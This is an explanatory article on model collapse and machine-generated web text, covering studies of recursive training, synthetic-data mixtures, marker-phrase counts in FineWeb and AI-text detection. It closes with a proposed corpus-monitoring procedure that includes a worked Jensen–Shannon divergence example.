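| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The human text also allows a lost word to return. Real models are more complicated than this example. They build words from smaller pieces, so they can produce a word that was not in their training data. They also have sources of error besides chance, and Shumailov and colleagues list two: limits on what a model can represent and flaws in the training procedure.

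"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The model then continued every passage in the training set, and its continuations became the training set for the next generation. Perplexity on the original Wikipedia test data was 34 after training on the human text and rose by 20 to 28 points over the following generations (higher perplexity means worse predictions). When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

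The first setup is far from how companies train models, since nobody discards all human text after one round. The team also generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web accumulate, so experiments should add generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on short children's stories. The models' predictions got worse with every round when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed as good or improved when the output was added to all the earlier data.

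A larger training set explains only part of the difference. In another test, the replacement data grew to the same size as the accumulated data but contained only generated text. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

Their mathematical argument uses a simple regression model, in which the error added in each round depends on the method:

- With replacement, every round adds the same amount, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …
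- With a growing set of purely generated data, it grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which slows down but has no upper limit.
- With accumulation, it grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.65.

The result eases concern about runaway failure but provides little evidence about human usage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment contained no human text. A bounded error can also include a lasting shift in vocabulary. By the fifth round, the original stories made up only a fifth of the accumulated data.

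Later theory mostly supports keeping human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises proofs that mixing in clean data reduces collapse in several kinds of model. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists in mixed data. In this "strong model collapse", even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts that share as low as 0.1%, while other researchers citing the same work give 1%.

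This disagreement is partly about how to define model collapse. Gerstgrasser's team asks whether error grows without limit over many rounds of training, while Dohmatob's team asks whether more data keeps helping. A model's error could stay bounded even after more data stopped helping. *Context Collapse* notes a complaint that researchers have used "model collapse" for several distinct failures.

### Experiments on mixed data since 2025

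The largest of these experiments found that the kind of generated text matters more than whether any is present. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered Common Crawl text with text from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had either rephrased web pages or written new material in the style of a textbook. They judged the models by their loss, the average log-perplexity on unseen text from a range of sources.

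| Generated text | Used alone, compared with Common Crawl | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rephrased as clear, Wikipedia-like prose | No clear advantage | About 30% |
| Pages rephrased as questions and answers | No clear advantage | About 50% for small models, falling towards 30% |
| New textbook-style chapters | Notably worse | Often under 5% for small models, rising with scale |

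With large amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. This is direct evidence against the claim that any generated text makes a model worse. However, textbook-style text caused some of the damage that collapse theory predicts. A 67% share gave worse results than Common Crawl, while a 33% share gave better results after about 20 billion tokens of training.

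Text rephrased by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more useful as training data than text rephrased by one with 8 billion, and was sometimes less useful.

Kang and colleagues also counted individual words. The generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, whose word frequencies were closest to those of the test data. Yet Common Crawl didn't produce the best models. A developer who watches only the loss could therefore miss a shift in vocabulary, or even see the loss improve during the shift. The study covers a single round of training, so it can't show what happens when the resulting models generate the next training set.

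Other experiments cover several rounds of training. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, over seven generations on data that is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% generated text. The 0% chain separates the effect of contamination from that of repeated training. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) uses larger models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with up to 50% generated text over one to three rounds. It deliberately leaves out the mixture of many models' output found in a web crawl.

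Loss can also stay low while variety falls, so *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) measures the share of distinct word sequences as well as perplexity. Changing the training method may help too. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), models that ignored tokens they already predicted with high confidence tolerated over 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began. A model trained this way could resist collapse but still learn inflated frequencies for marker words.

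### Planned rewriting and unlabelled web text

Developers already rewrite web text on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA training set that includes rephrased Common Crawl pages. Some earlier datasets had filtered out 90% of the data, which left too little for very long training runs.

A developer who rephrases pages knows which model wrote each new version, from what prompt and from which human page. The developer can also test several shares of rephrased text and remove the text if it does harm. With machine-written pages from a crawl, the developer knows none of this, and the share depends on what the web contains. Some of those pages started from a human draft, but others resemble the textbook-style text that did worse in Kang's experiments. The benefits of planned rephrasing therefore don't show that unlabelled machine-written web text is harmless.

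Rewriting text with a model changes its vocabulary, even when the rewriting is useful. If a developer combined 30% rephrased text with 70% from a recent English crawl in which models wrote a third of the words, models would have written about 53% of the whole training set. The developer might know only about the rephrased portion.

Studies of data filtering that use older data can't settle how much machine-generated text matters in training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl would outperform those trained on the filtered versions it tested. But its data came from before 2023 and probably contained little AI text, and the paper predicts that share will grow.

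### Marker phrases in FineWeb

The AI company Hugging Face made one of the first direct checks of a training corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public English training set of 15 trillion tokens, built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to 2024. For each snapshot, the longer online report, *FineWeb*, gives the combined frequency of seven words and phrases, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". That frequency was roughly constant until the spring 2023 snapshot, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

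The long flat period makes the count more convincing, because a gradual change in human style should have appeared earlier. But the count doesn't measure the share of pages that are machine-generated, because people also write "dive into" and "intertwined", and many generated pages contain none of the seven phrases. Hugging Face acknowledges both problems.

Hugging Face also tested whether training on newer snapshots produced worse models. It trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, 192 models in all, using 27 billion tokens per model. Performance varied considerably between snapshots, and models trained on the last few did well. The company could not explain the differences and concluded only that generated text didn't seem to do drastic harm at this scale.

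That conclusion applies to a web with much less AI text than today's. Visokay and colleagues estimate that even among .com pages, only 7.0% contained AI text in February and March 2024, around the time of the last snapshots in the comparison. Repeating the test on snapshots from 2026 would be far more informative.

FineWeb's filters remove pages with too many short lines, repeated lines or lines without final punctuation. They were not designed to find machine-written text, and fluent model prose rarely has these faults. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched 443 million FineWeb documents for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated gibberish, and found one. The language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One such page does no harm, but it shows that text can pass a quality filter without being written by a human.

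### DeGenTWeb and the detector that stopped working

In *DeGenTWeb*, Sichang Steven He and colleagues (2026) estimated how many websites consist mostly of machine-written prose. For each site, they took 15 English pages with enough text, removed text repeated across pages, and scored the rest with the Binoculars detector. A simple classifier then used the spread of these scores to label the site as machine-written or not. With one page per site, the method missed about 15% of machine-written test sites. With 15 pages, it missed about 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014.

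They applied it to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and grouped them by the date of the earliest page in the sample. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% of sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025. It then dipped, and was 20.9% for January to July 2026.

The dip is probably a measurement error. In September 2026, the team made 67 sites with an updated website builder from Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The team therefore treats its estimated shares of machine-generated sites as lower bounds.

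This may also help explain why Binoculars and Open Pangram disagreed so much in Visokay's audit. The Wix test makes it more likely that Binoculars was failing to detect text from the newest models, although many pages in those snapshots came from older models.

Existing sites can change too. Among 34,172 sites with dated pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% shifted clearly towards machine-like scores. When the team shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% showed such a shift. A corpus builder who approved a site in 2021 would need to check it again.

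### A monitoring procedure

These studies suggest a way to monitor the web text that both corpus builders and model developers use. The combination of steps is inferred from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The failures listed for each step are also inferred unless a named study observed them.

1. Choose several snapshots from before 2022 as a permanent baseline. Comparing them with each other shows how much word frequencies vary without language models, so this step catches false alarms from ordinary variation. It misses older spam and machine translation, which are already in the baseline, and it can't predict how people's own usage would have changed.

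2. Sample and process every new snapshot in the same way. Visokay and colleagues draw 20,000 domains from each one, in tiers that cover fixed percentages of the PageRank ranking, because the number of domains changes. The cleaning software must stay the same too. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that passages from seven training sets could be told apart fairly reliably, although all seven came from Common Crawl. This step catches changes caused by new filters. It misses changes in what the crawler can reach, such as newspapers that start to block it. Following a fixed group of sites as well would reveal some of those.

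3. Refresh the marker list every few months. Ask current models to write new texts and edit baseline texts, then calculate each word's overuse ratio. The old lists should continue as separate series, because a change of list can look like a change in language. Marker counts are cheap and catch new model habits early. They miss text from which writers have deleted the markers, and they rise in the same way when people adopt the words.

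4. Estimate the machine share with at least two different detectors and correct for their errors. The baseline gives the false positive rate, while sensitivity has to come from fresh output by current models. This catches machine-written text without known markers. It misses much lightly edited text, and also new models until someone tests them. The baseline can't show whether the detector has begun to flag more human writing since 2022, so the test set should include some recent text of recorded authorship.

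5. Report every result by language, type of site and page length. In Visokay's data, the proportion of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3% between 2019 and 2026. Detectors work better on longer pages, so the flagged share could rise for that reason alone. Separate figures catch this, as well as changes in small languages. If models went from writing none to half of the text in a language that makes up 0.5% of a corpus, the overall share would rise by only a quarter of a point. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse would harm such languages most. The weakness of this step is that small groups give imprecise estimates, often in languages where nobody has tested the detectors.

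6. Measure the distance between the full word distributions of the new snapshot and the baseline. This catches changes in words that nobody thought to put on a list. It misses changes in word order or meaning, and it can't identify the cause of a change.

If a detector's estimate falls while newly chosen markers keep spreading, the detector needs testing before anyone reports a decline. The dip in DeGenTWeb could have been such a case.

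### Calculating the distance between word distributions

A common choice for the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be a word's share of all words in the baseline, Q its share in the new snapshot and M the average of the two. Then:

divergence = ½ × sum of [P × log2(P ÷ M)] + ½ × sum of [Q × log2(Q ÷ M)]

The sums run over all words, and a word with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result, in bits, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Kang's team used a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares P with Q directly and becomes infinite if a word in the first distribution is missing from the second. Averaging the two distributions avoids infinite values, which is important when new words keep appearing.

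For a small example, suppose a vocabulary contains only three verbs.

| Verb | Baseline (P) | New snapshot (Q) | Average (M) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explore | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 0.001 |
| examine | 45% | 35% | 40% | 0.005 |
| delve | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 0.035 |

The divergence is about 0.040 bits, and "delve" accounts for 86% of it. Listing the contributions shows an analyst which words to investigate.

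A single word has far less influence in a full vocabulary, where a rise from 10 to 31.6 occurrences per million adds only about 0.000004 bits. Two random samples of 10 million words from the same source, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, would differ by roughly 0.002 bits by chance. The samples therefore need to be large and equal in size, and the contributions of individual words matter more than the total.

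An alarm also needs a threshold, which should come from comparing many pairs of baseline samples. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus by how far its vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability differ from those of text written before generative AI. Its first threshold raised about four times as many false alarms as intended. Setting the threshold on a separate pool of clean text, with a more stable estimate of how the measures vary together, brought the rate close to the target.

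A large distance is a reason to investigate before deleting any text. A pandemic or an election can also move the distribution a long way, even when people wrote every word. Deleting text at once could do more harm than good. In a small training test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination, but found a risk in removing more text than was contaminated.
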